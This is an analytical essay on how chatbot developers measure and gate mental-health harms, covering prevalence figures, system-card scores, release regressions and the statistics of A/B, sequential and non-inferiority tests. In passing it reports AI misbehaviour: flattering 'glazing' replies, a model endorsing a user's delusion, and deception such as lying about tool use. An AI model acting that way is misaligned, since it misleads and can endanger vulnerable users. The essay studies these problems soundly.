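Even a comparison with a perfectly matched population rate could miss harm that is offset by benefits to other users. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone and 1.2 million users showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the exposure prevalence would be 0.15%. It would still be 0.15% if ChatGPT seriously harmed 60,000 people by driving them to such planning and talked 60,000 others out of it.

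The share of users with signs of suicidal planning may also rise because a new version responds with more understanding and people confide in it more. It may fall if the new version answers every mention of suicide with a curt refusal and people stop mentioning it. A threshold based on exposure alone would then favour the worse version.

People may tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. According to Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Sophie Rottenberg wrote for months to a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry before she died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal. An exposure estimate would have counted her in any week when she wrote explicitly about planning suicide, however well ChatGPT answered.

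Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception, because it can't occur without ChatGPT and so has no background rate to subtract. But the 0.15% figure still isn't a rate of attributable harm. OpenAI counted users who showed "potentially heightened" attachment, and didn't measure whether they had lost friends, sleep or work as a result, or how they would have coped without ChatGPT.

Exposure prevalence is more useful in an A/B test, where both groups start with about the same share of vulnerable people. If each group had 8 million users, about 12,000 in each would show signs of suicidal planning in a week. A 3% difference between the groups would be larger than chance usually produces, and so good evidence that the new version had changed something. The developer would still have to read conversations to find out whether the new version had made people more suicidal or only more willing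 to talk about it.

### Demands for proof

Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years and led its product safety team, criticised the disclosure in The New York Times the next day. Two weeks earlier, Altman had announced that the company had mitigated the mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler wanted evidence that the problems had been mitigated, and wrote that users deserve "more than just a company's word", as quoted in Greenbot's *OpenAI admits 1.2 million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly*.

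In *Moral hazard*, an edited reprint in DT Next, Adler proposes regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. He also objects that OpenAI left out the historical figures that would show whether things had improved.

The objection is right about prevalence, for which OpenAI gave no earlier estimate, but OpenAI did compare the models' answers over time. An earlier prevalence figure would have been weak evidence about safety, since prevalence can change for reasons unrelated to how well the model responds. The absolute rate of bad answers in real use, before and after the October update, would have been more useful for testing Altman's claim.

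Before the disclosure, Adler had warned in his newsletter that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes the passage. OpenAI chose the definitions, ran the classifier and graded its own improvement, and outsiders couldn't repeat any of these steps. The figures could still be accurate. OpenAI did publish the unflattering estimate that over a million users a week may be planning suicide, and Robin Feldman, a law professor, praised the company for sharing the statistics, according to Greenbot. But if a company publishes only when it has an improvement to announce, readers won't learn when its models get worse.

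Platformer, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, hoped for new data within six months or a year showing whether the changes had reduced the harms. It also questioned one of OpenAI's examples of a good answer. In the example, a user would rather talk to AI than to people, and ChatGPT gently recommends human company, then asks what makes its own conversations feel easier or better. Platformer's author doubted that inviting a compliment is a good way to reduce dependence. If he is right, a grader that follows OpenAI's taxonomy could count as successes some answers that encourage the user to keep chatting.

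Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told Platformer about possible product changes, such as a button for contacting a hotline and better use of ChatGPT's memory. His published remarks included no promise of further figures. OpenAI had cautioned in its post that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools would evolve. A developer can deal with this problem by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations and publishing both results.

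### What the companies have published since

OpenAI appears not to have published a newer prevalence estimate by December 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reported more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations, but it didn't update the rates. NPR was still using the 0.15% figure in August. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers in October, but the findings in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* are about time spent on ChatGPT and reactions to break reminders. Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That figure measures the quality of answers, not how many users are in crisis.

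The closest counterpart is Anthropic's January 2026 study of Claude conversations, in which Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability, such as acute crisis or imminent danger, in about one conversation in 300. Strong emotional attachment was rarer, at about one in 1,200 conversations, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. In 0.048% of conversations, the study found signs that users had come to believe something false and acted on it. The researchers consider this figure a lower bound.

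Anthropic's figure of one in 300 is 0.33%, about twice OpenAI's share for suicidal planning, but this doesn't mean Claude's users are worse off. Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI counted users, and Anthropic's category is broader. The companies also have different users. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development.

Sharma and colleagues published more about their classifier than OpenAI did. In over 95% of cases, its rating was within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. But a moderate case rated as severe still counts as being within one level. If moderate cases are ten times as common as severe ones, rating 5% of them as severe would inflate the measured severe rate by half. The published confidence intervals account only for sample size, not for this kind of error.

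The researchers also looked at change over time, which OpenAI's critics had asked for, using conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the researchers don't attribute the rise to any model, since the kind of people who submit feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Quarterly figures from OpenAI would have the same weakness unless OpenAI also compared model versions in randomly chosen groups of users.

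Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, instead asked users directly. The company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). The time they spent with Claude was almost unrelated to their wellbeing. Anthropic stressed that the study can't show whether AI use affects wellbeing. The study is also too small to detect rare crises. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about three of the 2,192 people would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and people in crisis may be less likely to answer a survey.

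Outsiders have gained some access to the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three research groups design studies that year, though its own staff collected the data for them. The nonprofit Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic. It ran over 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models and found that newer ones respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with roleplay and creative writing about suicide. This work independently checks how models respond, but an independent estimate of how many people are in crisis would require access to a representative sample of real conversations.

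Common Sense Media, an American child safety organisation, has also applied a numerical limit. It tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers with more than 4,000 prompts and required it to pass 95% of the tests in each category of harm. ChatGPT fell short in three of five key categories, according to Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?*. OpenAI replied that the testing didn't accurately reflect how its safeguards work, partly because parental controls can take hours to activate. Common Sense Media's limit doesn't bind OpenAI, and it applies to test prompts rather than to ordinary use. If OpenAI had applied the same limit to its own tests in October 2025, the new GPT-5 would have passed on emotional reliance, with 97%, but failed on suicide, with 91%, and on psychosis and mania, with 92%. Users would then have kept the August version, which scored 77% on suicide and 27% on psychosis and mania.

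## Emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies as standard pre-release tests

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its *baseline safety tests*, the standard set whose results it reports in a new model's system card. These tests are a natural place for a threshold that blocks release, because OpenAI runs them on every version before anyone uses it. The scores since then show how well such a threshold could work.

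### What a test item contains

In the original format, each item is a conversation that ends with a user message. The model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it against OpenAI's policy. The score, called *not_unsafe*, is the share of replies that the policy doesn't forbid. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two new sets of items, one on emotional reliance and one on mental health, which covers signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. Self-harm already had its own tests. A cold or useless reply can still pass if it breaks no rule.

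OpenAI builds the test items from cases that its existing models handled badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), they are typically very long conversations in which an older model has already misbehaved. In an invented example, a user has come to believe over 80 messages that a television presenter is sending him signals, and the older model has agreed with him throughout. He now asks how to answer her, and the new model has to contradict what the chatbot has told him so far. Few real conversations are this difficult, so the failure rate on the test can't serve as an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

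This way of choosing items can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of sensitive conversations and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first model fails every item and the second fails 1%, although neither is safer. Selection may have exaggerated the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because models from the same company probably share many failures and OpenAI also found fewer bad answers in real use after its October update.

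### The same models with different scores

OpenAI tested the GPT-5 versions of 15 August and 3 October 2025 and published the results in October. It published scores for the same two versions again in November:

| Test | Version of GPT-5 | October card | November card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | August | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| | October | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Mental health | August | 0.273 | 0.251 |
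| | October | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Self-harm (intent) | August | 0.874 | 0.893 |
| | October | 0.933 | 0.893 |

Both cards identify the models by date, so the difference probably comes from the test or from chance variation in the replies. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change. If a release rule had required a score of at least 0.6 on emotional reliance, the August model would have failed in October and passed in November.

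A relative rule would have worked better for emotional reliance, because both cards show the October model failing about 95% less often than the August model. For self-harm, though, the October card shows failures falling by almost half, from 12.6% to 6.7%, while the November card shows no improvement. A comparison between two versions can therefore also depend on when the developer runs the test.

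In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the fast "Instant" version of GPT-5.2 scored 0.995 on mental health and 0.938 on emotional reliance. The "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.915 and 0.955. OpenAI wrote that the new models had especially improved in these areas. Three of the four scores did rise from GPT-5.1, but the Instant version's emotional reliance score fell slightly, from 0.945.

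GPT-5.1 Instant has the same score on both new tests in the November and December cards, which suggests that the tests hadn't changed. If so, emotional reliance failures rose more than fourfold in two releases, from 1.4% for the October GPT-5 to 6.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant. A rule that compares each version only with the previous one would have judged GPT-5.1 on the rise from 1.4% to 5.5%, and GPT-5.2 only on the rise from 5.5% to 6.2%. To judge GPT-5.2 on the whole rise, the developer would have to compare it with the best earlier version.

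### From fixed dialogues to simulated users

OpenAI changed its test format before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 because models scored so high on the earlier tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement (*saturation*). The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a realistic but adversarial simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and responds to what it writes. The grader checks every reply from the model instead of only the last one, and the score is the share of replies that comply with the policy.

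In a simulated dialogue, the model responds to the consequences of its own earlier mistakes, rather than to an older model's mistakes as in a fixed dialogue. If it flatters the user early on, the user may become more demanding, and the model may be less able to disagree later. A simulated dialogue is therefore closer to how a delusion or a dependence might develop over weeks of real use. But two models no longer answer the same messages, so part of the difference between their scores may come from the conversations they happened to have.

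The score also doesn't measure how many conversations contain a failing reply. Suppose each conversation has 20 replies and the model scores 0.901, so 9.9% of replies fail. If the failures are independent, 88% of conversations contain at least one. If they all occur in conversations where every reply fails, only about 10% do. Both patterns produce the same score, though the second might be much more dangerous for the people affected.

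*GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade*, an outside commentary, argues that GPT-5.2 had already saturated the simulated tests and that OpenAI is probably either training its models to do well on them or too easily satisfied with good results. The mental-health test does look saturated, since GPT-5.2 Instant scored a perfect 1.000. Scores on the self-harm test can still improve, and even a saturated test can detect a much worse new version.

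The new format didn't make the scores more stable. OpenAI published these self-harm results from simulated conversations in three cards:

| Model | March 2026 card | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.920 | 0.976 | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | | 0.913 | 0.839 |

In the March figures, GPT-5.3 Instant failed about 11% more often than GPT-5.2 Instant. In the May figures, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), it failed three times as often. A non-inferiority margin of 25% would have allowed GPT-5.3's release on the March figures and blocked it on the May figures. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.3 in the May figures but slightly better in the August figures.

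OpenAI says it scores the latest versions of its older models, which may have changed since launch, and that results vary between runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card, adds that policies, graders and data also change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards. The advice is reasonable, but these changes mean that an absolute limit such as 0.9 has no lasting meaning unless the developer freezes a copy of the test. A frozen test would become outdated, and the developer might train its models to pass it. OpenAI could keep a frozen set alongside the changing one and report scores on both.

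Comparing companies is even harder, because each company can choose its own test items and write its own policy. An outside group can avoid this problem by giving every model the same test, as Transluce did with its simulated users.

### Tests for teenagers

The August card also contained OpenAI's first dedicated tests for users under 18. The policy is stricter for teenagers in areas such as emotional reliance and eating disorders, so a reply that passes for an adult can fail for a 15-year-old. OpenAI was replacing GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna:

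| Under-18 test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |

OpenAI described the overall results as strong and broadly comparable with those of GPT-5.5, with no statistically significant differences. But the eating-disorder score rose from 0.635 to 0.808, which would be clearly significant even with only 100 independent test conversations per model. Either the test is very small or OpenAI meant only that nothing had become significantly worse. Even after the improvement, about one reply in five failed on these deliberately difficult cases.

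A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renamed the metric *safe completion rate*. It now covers the model's actions as well as its words, because newer models can use tools. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, but it runs its main tests without the safeguards built around the model. The under-18 scores therefore better reflect what a teenager would see, provided OpenAI knows or correctly guesses that the user is under 18.

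The Astra card also describes tests in which the conversation as a whole reveals that the user is thinking of self-harm or violence, but no single message does. Astra improved significantly on these tests. They address a weakness of any test built from known failures, which can include only what the developer has already noticed, because indirect hints are the easiest to miss.

### Regressions that didn't stop a release

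OpenAI describes these tests as part of its safety review before deployment, and its system cards suggest that some standard exists. The GPT-5.2 card states that a model "meets safety launch requirements" on a self-harm test with images, and the GPT-5.5 Instant card mentions a "safety bar", but neither gives a number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI would have investigated further if a forecast of failures in real use had worsened more substantially, but it doesn't specify by how much.

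The releases themselves are more informative. In 2026, OpenAI launched at least four models that scored lower than their predecessors in simulated conversations:

| Model | Test | Predecessor | New model | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March) | Self-harm | 0.920 | 0.911 | Regression |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.937 | None given with the scores |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | Emotional reliance | 0.995 | 0.963 | Not statistically significant |
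| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | Statistically significant regression |

The April figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The August case is the clearest, because the share of bad replies about self-harm tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI judged that the increase was unlikely to be due to chance. It released GPT-5.6 Sol anyway, noting that bad replies hadn't increased in experiments with real users. It had given the same reason in March and May. Evidently, a significant regression on this test doesn't block a release by itself.

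Bad replies are so rare in ordinary use that an experiment can easily miss an increase, and OpenAI didn't publish the size of the August experiment. In all three cards, OpenAI promised to investigate why the tests and the experiments disagreed, but the May and August cards don't report what the earlier investigations found. OpenAI may be right to trust real conversations over simulated ones, but until it knows the reason for the disagreement, it can't tell whether the tests overstate the increase or the experiments miss it.

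Blocking the August release would also have withheld GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement in accuracy. It made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on several sets of difficult prompts, including one that covered medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.5 Instant's high self-harm score was also recent. The August card lists 0.839 for its original version, 0.852 after an update in May and 0.967 after another in June. GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse than the June version but better than the one OpenAI had launched three months earlier. A relative threshold would have blocked it because of the June improvement, which gives developers a reason not to improve a model just before replacing it.

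### "Not statistically significant" as a release rule

OpenAI often calls a new model comparable with the old one if the difference isn't statistically significant. For the fixed conversations, the GPT-5.5 Instant card uses an exact McNemar test. Both models answer the same prompts, and the test counts only those where one passes and the other fails. If the models were equally good, each would pass about half of them.

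Suppose among 200 prompts the new model fails 10 that the old one passed and passes 4 that the old one failed. The failure rate has risen by 3 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time, so the increase isn't significant by the usual 5% standard. With 400 prompts and the same pattern, the split is 20 to 8, the probability falls to about 4%, and the increase is significant. A developer that blocks only significant regressions can therefore pass more models by running smaller tests.

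In the same card, the score on hateful content fell from 0.904 to 0.827, and OpenAI still counted the two models as comparable. Emotional reliance failures in the table above also rose, from 0.5% to 3.7%, about sevenfold, but the increase was not statistically significant. With so few failures it may have been chance, but the lack of significance is not evidence that the new model was equally safe. A non-inferiority rule would reverse the burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that any worsening is smaller than a fixed margin, which is harder to do with a small test.

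Any numerical rule also has to allow for mistakes by the grader. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.2's failures on the self-harm test with images, it found that the grader had wrongly marked some acceptable replies as unsafe. But if staff review only the failures, they will find only errors that make the model look worse than it is, so they would need to review a sample of the passes as well.

### Why the capability thresholds are different

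OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for severe harm from three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has no threshold for harm to user wellbeing. A model reaches the "High" level in biology, for instance, if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

This threshold has no number either, but it has a written definition, and OpenAI applies a set of safeguards once it treats a model as High. It also applies them when in doubt. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way, but it treated the model as High because it was close to the threshold. OpenAI was also in doubt about the August self-harm regression, but it released the model without naming an additional safeguard.

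Reaching High doesn't prevent a release, and a rule for mental health wouldn't have to either. For example, a low self-harm score could require OpenAI to send more of the sensitive conversations to a safer model. OpenAI already did something similar when GPT-5.5 Instant regressed on sexual content, relying on an additional safeguard to keep graphic material from users.

Dangerous-capability tests check whether the model can do something at all, so OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.6 at its maximum reasoning effort. Mental-health tests measure how often the model fails in normal use, so OpenAI ran them at the lowest settings, which most conversations use. A mental-health threshold therefore needs an acceptable failure rate, while a capability threshold can describe something the model can do.

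Human performance could help set that rate. In the biological tests, OpenAI compares its models with experts, whose median score on one set of virology questions is 22.1%, but it compares mental health scores only with those of its earlier models. Crisis counsellors could write replies to the same test conversations, and the same grader could score them without knowing who wrote them. A model at 0.90 would be harder to defend if the counsellors scored 0.95. If they scored 0.85, the grader might be too strict, or the conversations might be too difficult for anyone to handle well.

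## GPT-5.1: releasing a model after small tests of rare failures

On 12 November 2025, OpenAI began to replace the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-5.1. Its announcement, *GPT-5.1* (2025), promoted the fast Instant version, ChatGPT's most used model, as "warmer by default" and more conversational. The same day, OpenAI published test scores showing that GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance. When OpenAI released the model, small A/B tests hadn't shown whether it also did worse in ordinary use, and the company kept measuring afterward.

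### The evidence on the day of release

OpenAI compared each version of GPT-5.1 with the corresponding version of GPT-5. For Instant, the baseline was the October update.

| Version | Area | Score on challenging conversations | Bad replies in the A/B test | Statistical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | Mental health | 0.944 → 0.883 | Slightly fewer | Low |
| Instant | Emotional reliance | 0.986 → 0.945 | More | Low |
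| Instant | Self-harm (intent) | 0.893 → 0.909 | No change | Low |
| Thinking | Mental health | 0.466 → 0.684 | Slightly fewer | Low |
| Thinking | Emotional reliance | 0.812 → 0.785 | Fewer | High |
| Thinking | Self-harm (intent) | 0.959 → 0.958 | Fewer | Low |

On the challenging conversations, Instant's failure rate doubled for mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and quadrupled for emotional reliance. In the A/B test, Instant also appeared to do worse on emotional reliance, but it appeared to do better on mental health. The test's only high-confidence result, which was for the Thinking version, also contradicted the scores from the challenging conversations. OpenAI therefore had good reason not to treat those scores as decisive, but it had little other evidence.

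The October version of GPT-5 is the right baseline for judging how the release affected people, because they were using that version the day before. OpenAI also pointed out that GPT-5.1 Instant did much better than the August version. *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, an outside commentary, notes that the change from August to October was much bigger than the change from October to GPT-5.1.

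Holding GPT-5.1 back would also have had safety drawbacks. GPT-5.1 Instant gave a safe reply to 97.6% of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, compared with 85.0% for the October version. It also scored better on harassment and hate.

Outsiders had trouble judging how much the lower scores mattered. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what its tests cover beyond the names of the categories. The commentary looks at one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user spilled coffee before a meeting and fears that everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5.1 Thinking replies that small mishaps make people more likable and praises the user's resilience. The commentary calls part of this reply "outright problematic glazing" (flattery) and compares it to GPT-4o.

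That reply came from the version that had improved on emotional reliance in the A/B test. Both judgments could be right, because Williams and colleagues define a failure in this category as encouraging harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation. A flattering reply can make the user want to come back without doing any of these things.

### How many replies a test needs

OpenAI attributed the low confidence to the "extremely low prevalence" of bad replies and the relatively small size of its A/B tests. A standard calculation shows how large a test would have to be.

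The developer has to choose two error rates. The *significance level*, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good. The *power*, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If p1 and p2 are the two failure rates, the approximate number of turns needed from each version is:

> turns per arm = 7.84 × (p1 + p2) / (p1 − p2)²

An *arm* is one of the two groups in the test. When failures are rare, the measured difference between the arms has a standard error of √((p1 + p2) / n), where n is the number of turns per arm. A difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), and 2.8 squared is 7.84.

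OpenAI didn't publish failure rates for GPT-5.1 Instant. The closest available figures are for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a slightly later model. Williams and colleagues measured its failure rates at 12.6 per 100,000 turns on emotional reliance and 3.5 per 100,000 on mental health.

| True failure rate of the new version | Turns per arm, emotional reliance | Turns per arm, mental health | Extra failures during the test |
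|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the old rate | 35,000 | 124,000 | 13 |
| 2 times | 187,000 | 672,000 | 24 |
| 1.5 times | 622,000 | 2.2 million | 39 |
| 1.25 times | 2.2 million | 8.1 million | 71 |
| 1.1 times | 13 million | 47 million | 165 |

The formula gives about 187,000 turns per arm to detect a doubling of emotional reliance failures, from 12.6 to 25.2 per 100,000. Detecting a 25% rise in mental health failures, from 3.5 to 4.4 per 100,000, takes about 8 million turns per arm. Halving the increase a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of turns. The first row is only a rough guide because the formula becomes inaccurate when it relies on a handful of failures.

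If emotional reliance failures had quadrupled in real use, as they did on the challenging conversations, a test with about 35,000 turns per arm would probably have detected the increase. OpenAI's low confidence therefore suggests that the real increase was much smaller or that the test was very small, but readers can't tell which without the sample size.

The apparent improvement on mental health is even weaker evidence. Suppose each version was tested on 100,000 turns and the new version's true failure rate was 25% higher. On average, the old version would produce 3.5 failures and the new one 4.4. But in almost a third of such tests, the new version would produce fewer failures and look like an improvement.

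More common problems are far easier to measure. In A/B tests before the next release, OpenAI found deception, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use, in 7.7% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's real traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. About 200 turns per arm would be enough to detect a difference that large.

ChatGPT has more than enough traffic for the bigger tests. At about 26 messages per user per week, roughly 310,000 people, or 0.04% of 800 million users, produce 8 million turns in a week. The limit is more likely the cost of grading. Williams and colleagues graded with a reasoning model at high effort, and all their samples from four releases total 1.3 million conversations.

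### When a test finds no failures

A small test may find no failures, but this only limits how high the true failure rate is likely to be. By the *rule of three*, if an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the fact that, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events is about e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3.

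If a test of 20,000 turns shows no mental health failures, the true rate could still be as high as 15 per 100,000, more than four times the rate of 3.5. At 3.5 per 100,000, half of all tests this size would show no failures, and at double that rate, a quarter still would.

To show that the rate is below 3.5 per 100,000, a developer would need about 86,000 turns without a single failure. But a model whose true rate was just under the limit would average about three failures in that many turns, so it would almost always fail the test. Even a model with a third of that rate would pass only about 37% of the time.

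The rule also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed more cautiously that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate they could be confident of detecting was about 2.9 per 100,000, compared with 0.4 under the rule of three.

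### Why the real requirement is larger

The formula assumes every turn is independent, but an A/B test assigns users to versions, and one user can account for many failures. Someone in a delusional conversation might get twenty bad replies in an evening. If failures always came in groups of four from the same user, the test would need four times as many turns, about 750,000 per arm instead of 187,000. The developer can avoid this by grading only one turn per user, but then 8 million turns require 8 million users, making the test 26 times as large.

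False alarms by the grader can hide part of a regression, just as they can hide part of an improvement. Suppose they account for 1.5 of the 3.5 reported failures per 100,000. If real failures then rose 25%, from 2 to 2.5 per 100,000, the reported rate would rise only from 3.5 to 4.0, and the test would need about 24 million turns per arm rather than 8 million.

More data can't fix the comparison if the grader makes different errors on the two versions. GPT-5.1 was deliberately made warmer. A grader that mistakes warmth for encouraging dependence would find a regression where there was none, and one that favors a warm tone might miss a real regression. To check for this, clinicians could review a sample of replies from both versions without knowing which version produced each reply.

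Timing also matters, because in the first few days people may test a new model with unusual questions or react to its tone simply because it is new. Emotional reliance may take weeks to develop, so a short test could miss it however many people took part. Williams and colleagues began measuring a later model, GPT-5.4, seven days after its launch. The delay would exclude the initial curiosity, although they don't give this as their reason.

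They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may have caused some of this variation. The variation is a strong reason to run both versions at the same time, because someone comparing the new version's first week with the old version's last could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the release.

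### Looking at the results early

A developer watching for harm will want to check the results every day. With ordinary statistics, this raises the false alarm rate well above the intended 5%, because each check is another opportunity for a significant difference to appear by chance. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary p-values and confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" when people monitor a test continuously and make decisions while it runs.

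Adjusting for clustering doesn't stop repeated checks from raising the false-alarm rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which each respondent made several choices and nothing had any real effect. The researchers calculated a p-value after every ten respondents, from the hundredth to the 2,500th. The false-alarm rate was severely inflated, even though the p-values allowed for several choices by the same person. A method designed for repeated checks kept the rate below 5%.

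Such *sequential tests* work particularly well for rare failures. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, count only the failures and record which version produced each one. If the arms are the same size and the versions fail equally often, the next failure is equally likely to come from either. If the new version fails twice as often, the next failure has a two-in-three chance of coming from it. A busy weekend affects both arms alike, so it doesn't distort the comparison.

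After each failure, their method updates the odds that the two versions differ. If the developer stops the test when these odds reach 20 to 1, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often anyone checks the results. In the simplest form of the method, which starts by treating all possible splits as equally likely, the test stops if the new version has 8 failures to the old version's 0, 11 to 1, or 14 to 2. A split of 6 to 0 would already be significant in an ordinary test where the results are checked only once, so a test that allows checking at any time is somewhat less sensitive.

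Companies already use these methods on a large scale. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that Adobe built into its commercial platform and evaluated on thousands of real experiments. Netflix uses sequential tests for *canary releases*, in which a few users get new software before everyone else. According to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), the system can stop a bad release automatically. A chatbot developer would have a harder job, because crashes can be logged automatically, but a person or a program has to read a conversation to find a bad reply.

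A sequential test limits false alarms, but a developer could still end the test early and announce that it found no significant increase. A release rule would therefore also need a minimum sample size.

### Oversampling risky conversations

Nearly all the turns in a random sample are about harmless subjects, so most of the grading is wasted. A developer can instead use a classifier that needs little compute to flag conversations that might be risky, grade many of these and only a few of the others, then weight the results to match ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

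If the classifier flags 1% of turns and these contain 90% of mental health failures, the failure rate among flagged turns is 315 per 100,000. The developer can then detect a 25% rise in that rate by grading about 90,000 flagged turns per arm instead of 8 million turns.

But the developer still needs about 9 million turns of real traffic from each version to find 90,000 flagged turns. Oversampling makes grading much less work, but just as many people have to use the new model.

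The developer also can't ignore the other 99% of turns, where the classifier may have missed failures that only the new version produces. The estimate from these unflagged turns is very unstable. If the developer grades 100,000 of them, a single failure adds about 1 per 100,000 to the overall estimate, which is more than a quarter of the total rate of 3.5. A failure among the flagged turns adds only about 0.01.

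### Putting the burden of proof on the new version

If a finding of "no significant increase" is enough for release, a weak test can miss a real increase in harm, and the old version's users bear that risk. In a *non-inferiority test*, the starting assumption is that the new version is worse by at least a fixed margin, and the developer must collect enough evidence to reject it.

The music service Spotify uses both approaches. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the company's rules for releasing a change. *Guardrail metrics* have to pass a non-inferiority test. For instance, a change meant to increase music listening may have to be shown not to reduce podcast listening by more than an agreed amount. Spotify also runs *deterioration tests*, in which it assumes that nothing has got worse until the data show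 otherwise. It runs these on its guardrail metrics and on others, such as the share of users whose app crashes.

Suppose a chatbot developer grades 200,000 turns from each version for emotional reliance, and the old version fails 25 times, close to the rate of 12.6 per 100,000. The non-inferiority margin is a quarter of the old rate, or about six failures.

| Failures, old version | Failures, new version | 95% range for the difference | "No significant increase" rule | Non-inferiority rule |
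|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | −20 to +6 | Release | Release |
| 25 | 25 | −14 to +14 | Release | Block |
| 25 | 33 | −7 to +23 | Release | Block |
| 25 | 42 | +1 to +33 | Block | Block |

The first rule doesn't block a release until the new version has 41 failures, 64% more than the old one. The non-inferiority rule allows a release only if the new version has 18 failures or fewer, because the upper end of the range has to stay within the margin. With a sample this small, a version exactly as good as the old one would usually fail the non-inferiority test.

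A developer would need a larger test, with about 7 million turns per arm, to have an 80% chance of clearing an equally good version on mental health with a 25% margin. Detecting a 25% increase would take about 8 million, so the two rules need similar amounts of data to work well. With too little data, the rule that blocks a release only when an increase is detected lets nearly everything through, while the rule that requires ruling out an increase above the margin blocks nearly everything.

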